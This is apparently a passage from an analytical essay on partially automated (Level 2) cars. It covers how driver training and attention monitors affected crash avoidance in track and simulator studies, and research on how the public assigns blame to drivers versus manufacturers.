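Supporters of informed safety can fairly say that these experiments tested only part of their proposal. The Volvo drivers received static knowledge, usually days before they needed it. The lesson covered potholes, kerbs, objects, faint lane markings, roadworks, pedestrians, animals and limits on braking and steering, so it had the same weakness as other long lists. It gave no practice in avoiding an obstacle. The descriptions in Virginia did not specifically mention either surprise.

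Dynamic knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, because the car had not detected the garbage bag. With a screen showing what the car had detected, the driver would have had about three seconds to notice that the bag was missing from it.

A better reply is to teach drivers to brake or steer whenever they would in an ordinary car, without waiting to see what the automated one does. Many of them waited because they were trying to predict the car's behaviour and were unsure or wrong, and this rule requires no prediction. Drivers would sometimes intervene unnecessarily, which at Level 2 usually means pressing a button to switch the system back on. Knowledge of particular limits would serve mainly to convince drivers that the rule is necessary. They would also have to practise it, since the habit of waiting develops through driving.

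Experiencing a failure might help establish the rule. The Virginia drivers became more attentive after a single surprise. But the 16 Volvo drivers who read the manual had also experienced a failure, when their car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the bag. Six did not correct the drift, and five later hit the bag. Practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to another, so a lesson should include several kinds.

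Monitoring and understanding also address different failures. A reminder gets a driver who is looking at a screen to look back at the road, but does little for one who is watching the road and waiting for the car to act. The most encouraging evidence for combining them comes from DeGuzman and Donmez's simulator study, where drivers with an attention monitor took fewer long glances away from the road if they had also had a lesson on their responsibility. Nobody has yet shown that the combination prevents crashes like those on the Volvo track. To detect a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%, researchers would need about 260 drivers, split into two equal groups. That is more than three times the 76 who had to avoid an obstacle on that track.

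### Whether drivers deserve the blame

When a Level 2 car crashes, the manufacturer's terms usually hold the driver responsible, and the public tends to agree. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people judge a crash in which a car had driven itself well for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming, depending on the version. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100.

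Participants put most of the blame on the driver, rating the car's blame about 65 points lower and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash. Yet they did not assign less blame to drivers they considered less able, or shift any of it to the manufacturer. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream made no significant difference.

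Beckers and colleagues call this a culpability gap and argue that blame should not exceed the driver's ability to prevent the crash. They illustrate this argument by plotting blame against ability on a diagonal. The two scales share no unit, but the main finding does not depend on the diagram.

A driver who starts reading the news gives up the ability to react, and can deserve blame for that decision even if the crash was unavoidable by the time it came. This is a good objection to judging blame only by whether the driver could have reacted. It is much weaker for a driver whose mind wandered after an hour of watching a car that needed no help, because people cannot decide to stay vigilant indefinitely. The maker knows this when it designs a system that depends on their vigilance.

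Informing drivers could make the unfairness worse if makers treat it as shifting responsibility to the driver. Of the 30 people who took the Volvo lesson and kept their hands on the wheel, nine still hit an obstacle in full view. A driver who did this would have no obvious excuse. But a maker that finds such a failure rate in its own tests can expect its customers to make the same mistake, and unlike them, it can change the car.
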